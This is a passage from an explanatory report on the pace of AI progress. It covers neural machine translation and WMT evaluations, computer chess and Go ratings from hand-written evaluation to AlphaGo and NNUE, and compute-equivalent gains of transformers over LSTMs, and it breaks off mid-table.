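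The other change, back-translation, mattered more. Statistical systems had always learned from untranslated German text through their language model, but neural networks had no good way to use it. In back-translation, a second network translates German text into English, and the main network trains on the resulting pairs. In Sennrich's comparison, this raised the neural score from 23.6 to 26.5, above the statistical system's 24.4. A good part of the old method's lead in 2015 therefore came from having more data it could use.

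### What readers noticed

At WMT in 2016, Edinburgh's neural system was best or tied for best in seven of eight translation directions among systems that used only the permitted training data. In four directions into English, raters scored it and a strong anonymous online service on 100-point scales. The neural system's average lead was much larger in fluency (75.6 against 66.9) than in adequacy (73.4 against 72.4).

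Graham and colleagues estimated progress at about two points a year. At that pace, the lead in fluency equals four years of progress and the lead in adequacy about half a year. These figures are rough because the two studies used different raters and language pairs. But fluency probably did improve more than adequacy, because the errors changed in the same way. For example, a German news item reported that officials of the Fed, the American central bank, had reversed some cuts. Edinburgh's phrase-based system wrote that the officials had made the cuts, while the neural system got the verb right but attributed the reversal to FedEx.

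Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues compared the two kinds of system in 2016 on English talks translated into German. Professional translators corrected the output, and the researchers counted the edits per 100 words. Sennrich reports these results:

| Edits per 100 words | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed, added or removed | 28.3 | 21.7 |
| The same, ignoring wrong endings | 23.2 | 18.7 |
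| Words moved | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Word-order errors fell by more than half. Errors in word endings alone, the difference between the first two rows, fell from 5.1 to 3.0. Word-choice errors fell less, by about a fifth.

Antonio Toral and Víctor Sánchez-Cartagena found much the same in 2017 across nine language directions. Neural output was more fluent, with better word order and inflection, but worse on very long sentences.

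Google's evaluation of its own switch to neural translation, by Yonghui Wu and colleagues in 2016, was the most favourable to the new method. Raters scored translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale of 0 to 6. The neural system closed between 58% and 87% of the gap between Google's phrase-based system and human translators, depending on the language pair. The sentences were isolated and fairly simple, which favoured the neural system because its known weakness was long sentences.

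### Where the old method still won

In 2017 Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained neural and phrase-based systems on increasing amounts of English-Spanish text. With about 0.4 million words, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based one 16.4. By 24 million words the neural system was ahead, 25.7 to 24.7, and with all 386 million it led 31.1 to 28.4. A phrase-based system with a much larger language model reached 30.4, only 0.7 behind the neural system.

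Neural systems' other weak point was unfamiliar subject matter. Koehn and Knowles trained systems on one kind of German text and tested them on another. When trained on medical text and tested on legal text, the neural system scored 3.9 and the phrase-based system 10.2. Phrase-based systems tended to leave unknown words untranslated, so readers could see the gap. The neural systems produced fluent text unrelated to the source. The one trained on medical text translated a line meaning "Look around you" as the title of an agency's work programme.

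Some of this disadvantage came from how the researchers set up the networks. Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed in 2019 that a network tuned for small datasets overtakes phrase-based systems with far less data than Koehn and Knowles had needed. Still, by 2016 the transition had happened for language pairs with plenty of translated text, but not for languages with a few hundred thousand translated words.

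### The transformer's first scores

Researchers measured progress over the next few years on WMT's 2014 English-German test. The best phrase-based entry of 2014 scored 20.7, and Google's neural system reached 26.3 in September 2016, a rise of 2.8 points a year. In June 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, which uses attention without a recurrent network, and reported 28.4. That gain of 2.1 points in nine months matched the pace of the previous two years, so scores on this test rose no faster with the architecture that now underlies nearly all language models.

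The Transformer's advantage was clearer in training computation. A single model scored 28.4 BLEU after training for three and a half days on eight GPUs. By the paper's estimate, this took about an eighth of the computation Google used to reach 26.3 with several models combined.

A year later, Sergey Edunov and colleagues reached 35.0 without a new architecture by training transformers on hundreds of millions of back-translated sentences. The additional data raised the score on this test by three times as many points as the transformer had.

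### Why BLEU cannot carry the series further

A longer BLEU series would be misleading, because BLEU favours some kinds of system over others. At WMT 2016, human judges ranked a rule-based system from the company PROMT first for English to Russian, though its BLEU was 22.3 and several systems ranked below it scored about 26. For Romanian to English, Edinburgh's neural system tied for first with an online service that scored 5.3 BLEU points higher. The statistical systems had weights tuned to maximise BLEU, which probably inflated their scores, so BLEU may understate the 2016 jump in quality.

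BLEU also counts words without regard to their importance. One early network translated "The indoor temperature is very pleasant" as a German sentence about an indoor pool. The translation is useless, even though most of its words match the reference.

The same translation can get different scores. Matt Post found in 2018 that BLEU varied by up to 1.8 points across common ways of splitting text into words before scoring, a difference equal to two years of progress at the Edinburgh pace. New systems may also have trained on test sets that have been on the web for years.

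### Large language models at WMT

By 2024 general-purpose language models led the field. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had not built as a translation system, won nine language pairs.

The 2025 campaign used harder texts and whole documents. For most language pairs, raters marked each error and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs, and in 10 of those it matched or beat the human translation. The human translation was in the top group for 6 of 15 pairs.

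Some of those results say more about the human translations than about the machines. The WMT references come from professionals, but do not go through the rounds of correction that a published book or a sworn document gets. The advantage also depended on the language:

| Translation into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human |
|---|---|---|
| German (from Czech) | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| Russian (from English) | 83.4 | 70.5 |
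| Japanese (from English) | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Icelandic (from English) | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Maasai (from English) | 9.8 | 9.6 |

In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania with little written text, the output was largely unusable. Raters barely agreed when they scored the same passages, so the low human score is hard to interpret.

Systems built only for translation had fallen well behind in the smaller languages. NLLB, a translation model Meta released in 2022, scored 24.1 in Icelandic, less than a third of Gemini's score.

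The automatic measures that replaced BLEU failed here in a new way. They are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, or language models told to grade a translation. They ranked Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every language pair but one, while human raters usually ranked it lower. Its developers had used such measures as the reward in training. For English to Egyptian Arabic, it ranked first on the automatic measures, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100, against 78.5 for the human translation. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems often wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error the automatic measures tend to overlook.

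We cannot compute the size of the step from dedicated systems to language models in years, the way the Edinburgh series allowed, because no fixed test covers both kinds of system and the method of human evaluation has changed from rankings to 100-point scores to marked errors. In 2025, WMT scored English to German only automatically. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to switch to contrastive evaluation, in which raters compare translations directly, and to have people judge almost every system instead of dropping the weaker ones based on automatic scores.

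*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gives a preliminary, automatic ranking of the 2026 entries in 21 language pairs. Human translators who corrected a draft did best, with an average rank of 1.3. Human translators who started from scratch averaged 13.3, about level with a small open model and behind GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Either leading systems now translate better than a professional's unaided first draft, or the automatic evaluator gives higher scores to polished text. Human ratings are needed to determine which explanation is right.

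## Chess and Go from hand-written evaluation to learning with search

Measuring progress in games doesn't require human raters because a game has a winner. Programs can play each other thousands of times, and the results give Elo ratings. Chess has a record of such ratings starting in 1984. Its main weakness is that a rating depends on the computer as well as the program, and the testers changed computers over time.

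### Search with a hand-written evaluation

A conventional chess program searches a tree of positions. It tries its own legal moves (about 35 in a typical position), then the opponent's replies, then its answers to those, down to some depth. The search rarely reaches the end of the game, so the program scores the positions at the bottom of the tree with an evaluation function. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move. For decades programmers wrote the evaluation function by hand, as a weighted sum of features such as material and king safety.

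A chess program can use alpha-beta search to skip most of the tree of possible moves. Suppose it has calculated that move A guarantees an advantage of 0.3 pawns. If the first reply it examines to move B leaves it a pawn behind, B is worth at most −1, because the opponent will choose that reply or a better one. The program can then reject B without examining the other replies.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites an estimate that a sixfold increase in computer speed lets a program search one level deeper in the game tree. In experiments from the 1970s, each extra level added about 200 Elo points up to a rating of 2,000, and fewer above that.

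### The Swedish rating list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against each other on standard hardware and publishes their ratings. Between 1985 and 2007 the best rating rose fairly smoothly, by about 50 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The only notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress.

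That year, the association moved some programs on the Swedish list from a 1.2 GHz computer to one that ran at twice the speed, with four processor cores and a 64-bit operating system. At the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead from its predecessor, Rybka 2.3.1. Two other rating lists, which kept their hardware, also rose sharply when Rybka 3 appeared, which suggests that the new computer did not cause the whole jump on the Swedish list.

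The association reported that the new hardware added 120 points to the average program. At 50 points a year, that is 2.4 years of progress, which leaves somewhat under two years attributable to Rybka 3. Grace checked the 120-point figure against tests of other Rybka versions. Each doubling of processors added 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system added about 30, so those two changes account for most of the gain.

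The top rating on the list then barely changed until 2012. A forecaster that year would have seen a jump followed by a stall, but the longer trend continued. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the top rating was 2902 in 2006 and 3529 in 2019, an average gain of 48 points a year.

AI Impacts copied the ratings from Wikipedia without verifying them. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) extends the series to 2023, but its figures up to 2019 were read off a video by hand. A jump equal to ten years of progress would be about 500 points, too large for small copying errors to hide.

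### Go before and after 2006

The same approach failed in Go. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, and nobody could write a good evaluation function, because the value of a stone often depends on fights that end dozens of moves later. Pascutto recalls in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* that computer Go had progressed "at a snail's pace" until 2006, when the best programs were about as strong as an average amateur.

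Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers developed that year, needs no evaluation function. To judge a position, the program plays out the rest of the game with mostly random moves and notes who wins. One playout means almost nothing, but the share of wins over thousands is a usable estimate. To decide which move to try next, the program borrows from research on playing slot machines with unknown payouts. A common version picks the move with the highest value of

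**wins ÷ tries + c × √(ln N ÷ tries)**

Here N is the number of playouts so far from that position, and c controls how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1, move A has won 60 of 100 playouts, and move B has won 12 of 25. A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B scores 0.48 + 0.44 = 0.92, so the program tries B next, although A has the higher win rate. B's bonus shrinks as the program tries it more, so if B keeps winning 48% of its playouts, the program prefers A again by the time B has had 50.

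Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, the free moves that the weaker player gets at the start. Each amateur rank, from the kyu grades up through the dan grades, is worth about one stone. By this measure, progress before 2006 looks better than Pascutto described. In the Ing Challenge, where programs played strong teenagers until 2000, the handicap fell by a little under one stone a year. It fell unevenly, dropping from 17 stones to 13 in one year and not changing in three others. Grace found a rise of close to one rank a year on the KGS Go server, where the program Zen played from 2009.

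If both figures are right, the new method hardly changed the rate of improvement. That is probably too simple, because the Ing record moved in two-stone steps and doesn't cover 2000 to 2006. A one-stone advantage also decides more games between strong players than between weak ones, so a constant rate of improvement in stones hides some acceleration.

The best results rose faster than the average ratings that Grace used. Zen was 1 dan in 2009 and 3 dan in 2010, according to *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, a mailing-list post from 2012. The post also describes a bet in which John Tromp, a strong amateur, beat the program Many Faces of Go 4–0 in 2010, then lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012. In March 2012 Zen reached 6 dan, where it won 62% of 58 rated games, according to *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, a forum thread from that month.

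Then progress slowed. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* records that a program given a seven-stone handicap beat a professional in 2010, and that Zen beat Masaki Takemiya with five stones and with four in 2012. In 2014, Crazy Stone still had a four-stone handicap when it beat Norimoto Yoda.

### Policy and value networks

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, kept the tree search and added two neural networks of the kind that had transformed image recognition. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. It learned first from games people had played on KGS, then from games against earlier versions of itself. The value network estimates who will win from a given position and learned from the outcomes of the program's own games.

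In the search, AlphaGo picks the move with the highest value of

**Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)**

Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability from the policy network, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for the position. When n is zero, the choice depends almost entirely on P, so the search ignores most of the 250 moves from the start. At the bottom of the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout.

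In 2014, before AlphaGo, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a neural network on professional Go games. Without any search, it beat GNU Go, a conventional program, in 86% of games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. DeepMind's networks without search played about as well as the best Monte Carlo programs. AlphaGo, which combined them with search, won 99.8% of its games against other programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0.

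### Was AlphaGo a decade early?

When DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called it a break from trend of at least a decade. He credited the observation to the DeepMind paper, but David Silver and his co-authors had written that people thought such a win was at least ten years away. Those expectations can be wrong even if progress is on trend.

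Miles Brundage, who was then working on how to model AI progress, replied that the comparison ignored how many more resources DeepMind had used. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, far more than any earlier Go program. DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's rival program had one or two. DeepMind also had a large set of human games to learn from, and it was unclear at the time how much AlphaGo's strength depended on them. Brundage wanted separate records for small and large projects, because comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone doesn't separate the effect of a new method from that of a larger budget.

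He also pointed out that hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2200 to well above 3000, the distance from amateur to professional. He argued that if the same project had started ten or twenty years later, its first version might have jumped from amateur to superhuman play with the same algorithms.

DeepMind's own ratings allow a rough calculation of the jump. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with about 230 Elo points and rate Crazy Stone, a 6-dan program, at 1929. At Grace's pace of one rank a year, the old trend is about 230 points a year. A program had first reached 6 dan 3.6 years before the match with Fan Hui, so the calculation subtracts those years from the jump.

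| AlphaGo's hardware | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone, at the old rate | Jump size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU, 48 CPUs | 2181 | 1.1 years | −2.5 years |
| 8 GPUs, 48 CPUs | 2890 | 4.2 years | 0.6 years |
| 176 GPUs, 1,202 CPUs (beat Fan Hui) | 3140 | 5.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 280 GPUs, 1,920 CPUs | 3168 | 5.4 years | 1.8 years |

By this measure, AlphaGo mostly made up for the stall after 2012. A forecaster who assumed the 2015 programs were on trend would calculate that AlphaGo was a jump of about five years. Getting a ten-year jump requires assuming a much slower earlier rate, such as the near-zero gain between 2012 and 2014.

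The table supports Brundage on the single GPU, where AlphaGo was only about a rank better than Crazy Stone, but supports him less on the big cluster. Going from 8 GPUs to 280 added 278 points, while the 8-GPU version was already 961 points ahead of Crazy Stone on 32 CPUs. In Grace's data, doubling the hardware of a Monte Carlo program added about 100 points, and less with each further doubling. Even at a steady 100 points per doubling, Crazy Stone would have needed nearly ten doublings, or about 800 times the computing power, to catch up. AlphaGo's single machine did not have nearly that much more computing power, so most of the lead came from the networks.

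Brundage also adjusts for timing. Facebook's program, a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search added, had gained two or three ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen with neural networks briefly played at about 7 dan in January 2016. Without AlphaGo, the record would probably still have jumped, but by less. Brundage concluded that it was unclear whether AlphaGo beat a properly adjusted trend, and that it was perhaps a few years early on reported performance, which fits the numbers better than an estimate of a decade.

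### What people had forecast for Go

In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in 2015. Brundage put Yamashita's error at one year. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, which makes the error two years. Either error is small for a linear extrapolation.

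The accuracy of Yamashita's forecast was partly luck. His trend line looked wrong for most of the period. By 2014 the best programs were well below it, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would have pushed the date back if he had redone the calculation then. The forecast came out nearly right because a new driver of progress arrived and made up the shortfall. The method is attractive because it did not require Yamashita to know what that driver would be, but he also had no way of knowing that one would arrive in time.

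Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone and gave Monte Carlo tree search its name, guessed in 2014 that beating a top professional without a handicap would take perhaps ten years, though he added that he did not like making predictions. He was right that progress with his own method was slowing, but wrong to treat that as a forecast for the whole field. The first strong neural networks for Go appeared within months. Even extrapolating the slowing trend would have given an earlier date than his. The handicap fell from seven stones in 2010 to four in 2014, or 0.75 stones a year, and at that rate it would have reached zero in 2019.

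Other forecasters came closer. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years off. Game AI researchers at a meeting around the same time generally agreed that a serious effort by a company like Google could speed up progress, and it did. Brundage complained that people had picked out the pessimists after the event to make AlphaGo look more sudden. The same concern about selection applies to Yamashita's forecast, which people remember because it came close.

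### Extrapolating Atari scores

Brundage then made his own forecasts for programs that researchers were training to play several dozen Atari video games. They scored each program as a percentage of a human tester's result. In April 2016 Brundage fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the best median score across the games, and in May he predicted a median of 190% to 250% by the end of the year. He reported that two DeepMind papers had median scores near that range's limits, one near the bottom and one near the top.

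He was 80% confident that the median would be between 300% and 500% at the end of 2017. That range covered both curves, so the result could not show which was right, though he leaned towards the exponential. Rainbow, the leading program that trained on a single GPU, reached 223%. Ape-X, which Dan Horgan and colleagues submitted to a conference in October 2017, reached 434%, but it learned from over 100 times as many frames of play, which hundreds of processors generated in parallel, so the forecast was right only because Ape-X used far more compute.

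His judgement about a single game was less accurate. He gave a 70% chance to clearly superhuman play on Montezuma's Revenge by the end of 2017, but it took until 2018. An average over dozens of games is easier to extrapolate because one unusually hard game barely changes it. All of these forecasts looked about a year ahead, and deep reinforcement learning drove progress throughout, so they are little evidence of how well extrapolation works when the driver of progress changes.

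### Learning from self-play alone

In October 2017 DeepMind removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used one network for both jobs, giving a probability pₐ for each move a and an estimate v of the result. In each position of a self-play game, the program ran a tree search and recorded the share of its tries that went to each move, πₐ. After the game it also knew the result z, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduced

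**(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ**

along with a small penalty on large weights. The left-hand term pushes the estimate towards the real result. The sum pushes the network's instinctive choice of move towards the choice it made after searching. A better network then makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better examples to copy.

AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke Jie. On DeepMind's scale, the program that beat Fan Hui was rated 3144 in October 2015, and AlphaGo Zero was rated 5185 two years later. Ratings therefore rose by about 1,000 points a year, over four times the earlier rate. Ratings that high come from games between closely related programs, which may exaggerate the gaps between them, but progress surely sped up.

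This also weakens the argument that AlphaGo led because of its hardware. AlphaGo Zero played on one machine with four of Google's own AI chips, while the version that played Fan Hui used 176 GPUs. The heavy use of compute had shifted from playing to training. OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet.

In December 2017 AlphaZero applied the same method to chess. It beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, with 28 wins and 72 draws in 100 games. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points, or two years of progress at the Swedish pace. Critics objected to Stockfish's settings, and in a later match of 1,000 games under better conditions the lead was closer to 50 points.

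AlphaZero never entered the Swedish list because DeepMind did not release it and it ran on chips that testers did not have. Conventional programs kept improving. In October 2019, Stockfish won back the main computer championship from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Stockfish's January 2020 version still had a hand-written evaluation, and its developers put it 150 points above the version that lost to AlphaZero.

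### A small network inside a conventional engine

In 2020, Stockfish replaced its hand-written evaluation with an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, and kept its alpha-beta search. The network had learned to reproduce the results of moderately deep searches on millions of positions. Leela uses a large network that needs a GPU, and it examines relatively few positions, whereas an NNUE is small enough to run on an ordinary processor. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program updates the affected part of the calculation and reuses the rest. Yu Nasu introduced NNUE in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

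Chess.com's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that searching with the network halved Stockfish's speed, though it still examined 500 times as many positions a second as Leela. Better evaluation of each position more than made up for the lost speed. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in the first tests the new version was about 90 Elo points stronger than the version with the old evaluation. Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote a shogi program, had predicted a gain of around 100 points almost a year earlier, according to *Stockfish NNUE*. He had the advantage of having seen the same change in shogi.

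Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish versions on the same processor, which avoids the problem that spoiled the 2008 figures. Version 12, released in September 2020, was the first with the neural network. The old rate below is measured from version 8 (November 2016) to version 11 (January 2020).

| Time for the whole game | Old rate, points a year | Gain with version 12 | Jump size | Later rate, to version 18 in January 2026 |
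|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 39 | 168 | 3.7 years | 42 |
| 60 seconds | 32 | 105 | 2.6 years | 26 |
| 144 seconds | 41 | 90 | 1.6 years | 25 |

Each player also gets a little extra time per move. The jump is about the size of the one in 2008, but this time the computer didn't change. It shrinks as thinking time grows, which makes sense if a deep search can recover some of the information the network provides. The table also covers only one engine. Leela was already about as strong in 2019 on a GPU, so the best result on any hardware jumped by less.

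At 60 seconds, Stockfish rose 91 points in the 14 months after version 12 and only 48 in the next four years. Stockfish's developers credited much of the early gain to a larger network and to training on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated. They removed the hand-written evaluation altogether in Stockfish 16.1 (2024).

At the shortest thinking time, version 18 is still four years ahead of the pre-2020 line. At the longest, it is about half a year behind, more likely because the scale has a ceiling than because the network doesn't help. Very strong players usually draw, and when nearly every game is a draw, a better program cannot gain much of a lead.

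Testers reduce draws by starting games from lopsided openings. Pohl (2026) has each pair of programs play both sides of such openings. Even so, 63% of his 39,000 games were draws, while White won 14,243 and Black won 41. Stockfish rose 64 points from version 16 to version 18 on his list, compared with 44 on the Computer Chess Index at its longest time setting. He calls his ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, because engines this far beyond human play have no realistic human rating.

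Version 19 came out in September 2026, and Pohl rates it 30 points above version 18. The average gain since version 16 is about 29 points a year, well below the Swedish list's 50. The two scales are too different to call this a slowdown in chess, and the remaining draws probably still hide some progress.

The two designs are now close in strength. For a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the top conventional engine, Reckless, at 4101 points and Leela, running on a GPU, at 4080 ± 21. The two designs also share training data, since Stockfish's developers used a strong Leela network to rescore the hundreds of billions of positions that version 19 learned from.

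## Language modelling from recurrent networks to transformers

Language modelling changed more completely than computer chess, where programs kept their old search and added a neural network to it. In 2017 and 2018, transformers replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard recurrent network, as the usual design. Yet the best-known estimate of how fast training methods improve shows no clear break in those years. Later experiments suggest this is because much of the transformer's advantage appeared only as developers trained with more compute.

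### How an LSTM reads a text

An LSTM reads a text in order, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It carries two lists of numbers from each token to the next, a memory c and an output h. At token t it computes

**cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ**

**hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)**

The network calculates new information, gₜ, from the current token and the previous output. It calculates the three gates, fₜ, iₜ and oₜ, from the same two inputs. The gates are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory stays, how much new information enters, and how much of the memory goes into the output. The function tanh keeps each value between −1 and 1.

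In the sentence "The keys to the old cabinet are", one entry of the memory might rise to 0.9 at "keys" to mark a plural subject. If the forget gate f stays at 0.98 for the next four words, the entry is still 0.83 when the model predicts "is" or "are". With a gate of 0.7, it would have fallen to 0.22. Training adjusts the weights that produce the gates.

A recurrent network needs the result of each step to compute the next, so a computer cannot start on token 1,000 until it has finished token 999, however many processors it has.

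### How attention relates all tokens at once

The transformer removes this chain. It keeps the attention of the earlier translation networks, but lets the tokens of one text attend to each other. The network turns each token into three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v, and computes

**αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ ÷ √d)**

**zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ**

The weight αᵢⱼ is large when the query of token i matches the key of token j, and d is the length of those lists. In a language model the sums cover only token i and the tokens before it, because otherwise the input would include the token the model is meant to predict. In the example, "cabinet" might put a weight of 0.6 on "keys", so the information that "keys" is plural arrives in one step, however far apart the two words are. A small network then processes each zᵢ separately, and the model stacks many such layers. Attention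 alone ignores word order, so the model also encodes each token's position.

No zᵢ depends on another z in the same layer, so a GPU can compute them all at once. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) contrasts recurrent networks, whose number of sequential operations grows with the length of the text, with transformers, which need a fixed number. A 12-layer transformer handles 1,000 tokens in 12 rounds, while an LSTM needs 1,000 steps. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so one pass gives a prediction at every position. When generating new text, a transformer still produces one token at a time.

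The drawback is that every token attends to every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the attention work. Running the operations in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce their number. Most estimates of the transformer's value are based on operation counts, so they leave out one of its main practical benefits, its ability to keep large numbers of chips busy.

### Loss and perplexity

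Researchers score a language model by the probability p it gave to each token that came next. The *loss* is the average of −ln p over a test text, and the *perplexity* is e raised to the loss. If a model gave the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.25, its loss would be 2.07 and its perplexity about 8. On average, it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

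A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Researchers call the lowest possible loss the *irreducible loss*. It differs between texts, and a model's loss also depends on how the model splits words into tokens, so losses are comparable only on the same text split the same way.

### An efficiency trend without a clear break

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compiled over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard texts, two from Wikipedia and one from the Penn Treebank. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

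No one observed this rate directly, since hardly any researcher trains a new model just to match an old score. It comes from a fitted formula:

**L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

L is the loss, N the number of weights in the model and D the number of tokens it trained on. Ho and colleagues assume that better methods have the same effect as multiplying N and D by factors that grow by a constant percentage each year. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model with the same N and D, the formula attributes the difference to four years of better methods. The researchers tried about 90 variants of the formula and chose among them by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to.

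At this rate, efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The compute that developers used grew about a millionfold over the same years, so most of the improvement came from using more compute. The researchers point out that their data do not directly show an efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold.

They also tested for a break by estimating the halving time before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, usually only slightly, but the difference was very pronounced for 2017. Sparse data from before 2017 are a likelier explanation for this than the transformer. The earliest transformer language model of the modern kind in the data dates from 2018, and if transformers had caused a sharp break, it should also appear at the 2018 cutoff, which it does not. Ho and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speedup,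 and that their test could have missed a smaller one.

### How much compute the transformer saved

The *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new method's performance. If an LSTM needs 10¹⁸ operations to reach a loss that a transformer reaches with 10¹⁷, the gain is 10×.

Estimates of the transformer's gain in compute differ even between versions of the same paper. In the first version, from March 2024, Ho and colleagues put the gain at 7.2× (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). The published version gives 9.6× (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). The estimated reductions in loss are much closer, at 4.6% and 5.4%. In these fits, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 5.5%, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

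People also attribute a figure of 60× to them, although neither version gives it as their estimate. It probably comes from a 2020 result they use as an example to explain the concept. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that a 2017 transformer needed 61× less compute to match a 2014 translation network. That figure also includes improvements others made between 2014 and 2017, such as adding attention to recurrent networks.

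Sanderson and colleagues derive their estimate of 20× to 50× from the translation results in the original transformer paper. The smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the best rival single model for English to French used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, or 23 times as many. The larger transformer did about as well as a combination of several rival networks that had used 52 times its compute. Combining networks takes a lot of compute for a small gain in accuracy, so the upper figure overstates the transformer's advantage.

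In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate a gain of about 77× at 2017 compute levels. The last column below converts each gain into years, assuming one halving every eight months.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first version | Fit to language models of all kinds | 7.2× | 1.9 |
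| Ho and colleagues, published | Same method, revised fit | 9.6× | 2.2 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Translation systems of 2017 | 20× to 50× | 2.9 to 3.8 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation, 2017 against 2014 | 61× | 4.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, extrapolated to 2017 compute | 77× | 4.2 |

These are not strictly jump sizes, because the eight-month rate is an average that already includes the transformer. Calculating a jump size requires the rate before 2017. Ho and colleagues tried to estimate a rate from the non-transformer models alone, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

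### LSTMs and transformers under the same conditions

Gundlach and colleagues trained their own networks instead of comparing published scores. They compared an LSTM built to the best practice from before the transformer, a modern transformer, and an old-style transformer without four later refinements. All three were trained on the same web text with the same tokenizer. The models were small, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs.

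The researchers took some care to be fair to the LSTM. They tuned the learning rate for each design at many sizes, checked that one LSTM layer worked better than two, and dropped a standard precaution against overfitting because it made the LSTM worse on this much data.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The estimated floor for the loss is 1.9.

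The refinements since 2017, which include different ways of encoding positions and of normalising the numbers inside the network, mattered far less. Their gains multiply to 3.55× when each is tested separately, but together they gave only 1.33×. Removing one part from a system built around it exaggerates what the part contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. Estimates that multiply the gains from many separate papers are probably too high for the same reason.

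### Why a better exponent gives a growing gain

For each design, the loss above the floor fits a power law in compute C:

**loss − 1.9 = A × C⁻ᵃ**

| Network | A | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Old-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The exponents look similar, but small differences matter because the curves are so flat. Halving the loss above the floor takes 2^(1 ÷ a) times the compute, which is about 31,000 times for the LSTM and about 2,400 times for the old-style transformer.

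Now give the old-style transformer 10¹⁸ operations. Its loss above the floor is 74.9 × (10¹⁸)^−0.089 = 1.87. For the LSTM to get there, C has to satisfy 39.7 × C^−0.067 = 1.87, which gives about 6.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The compute-equivalent gain is 62×. The same calculation at other budgets gives:

| Transformer's compute | Its loss above the floor | Compute the LSTM needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
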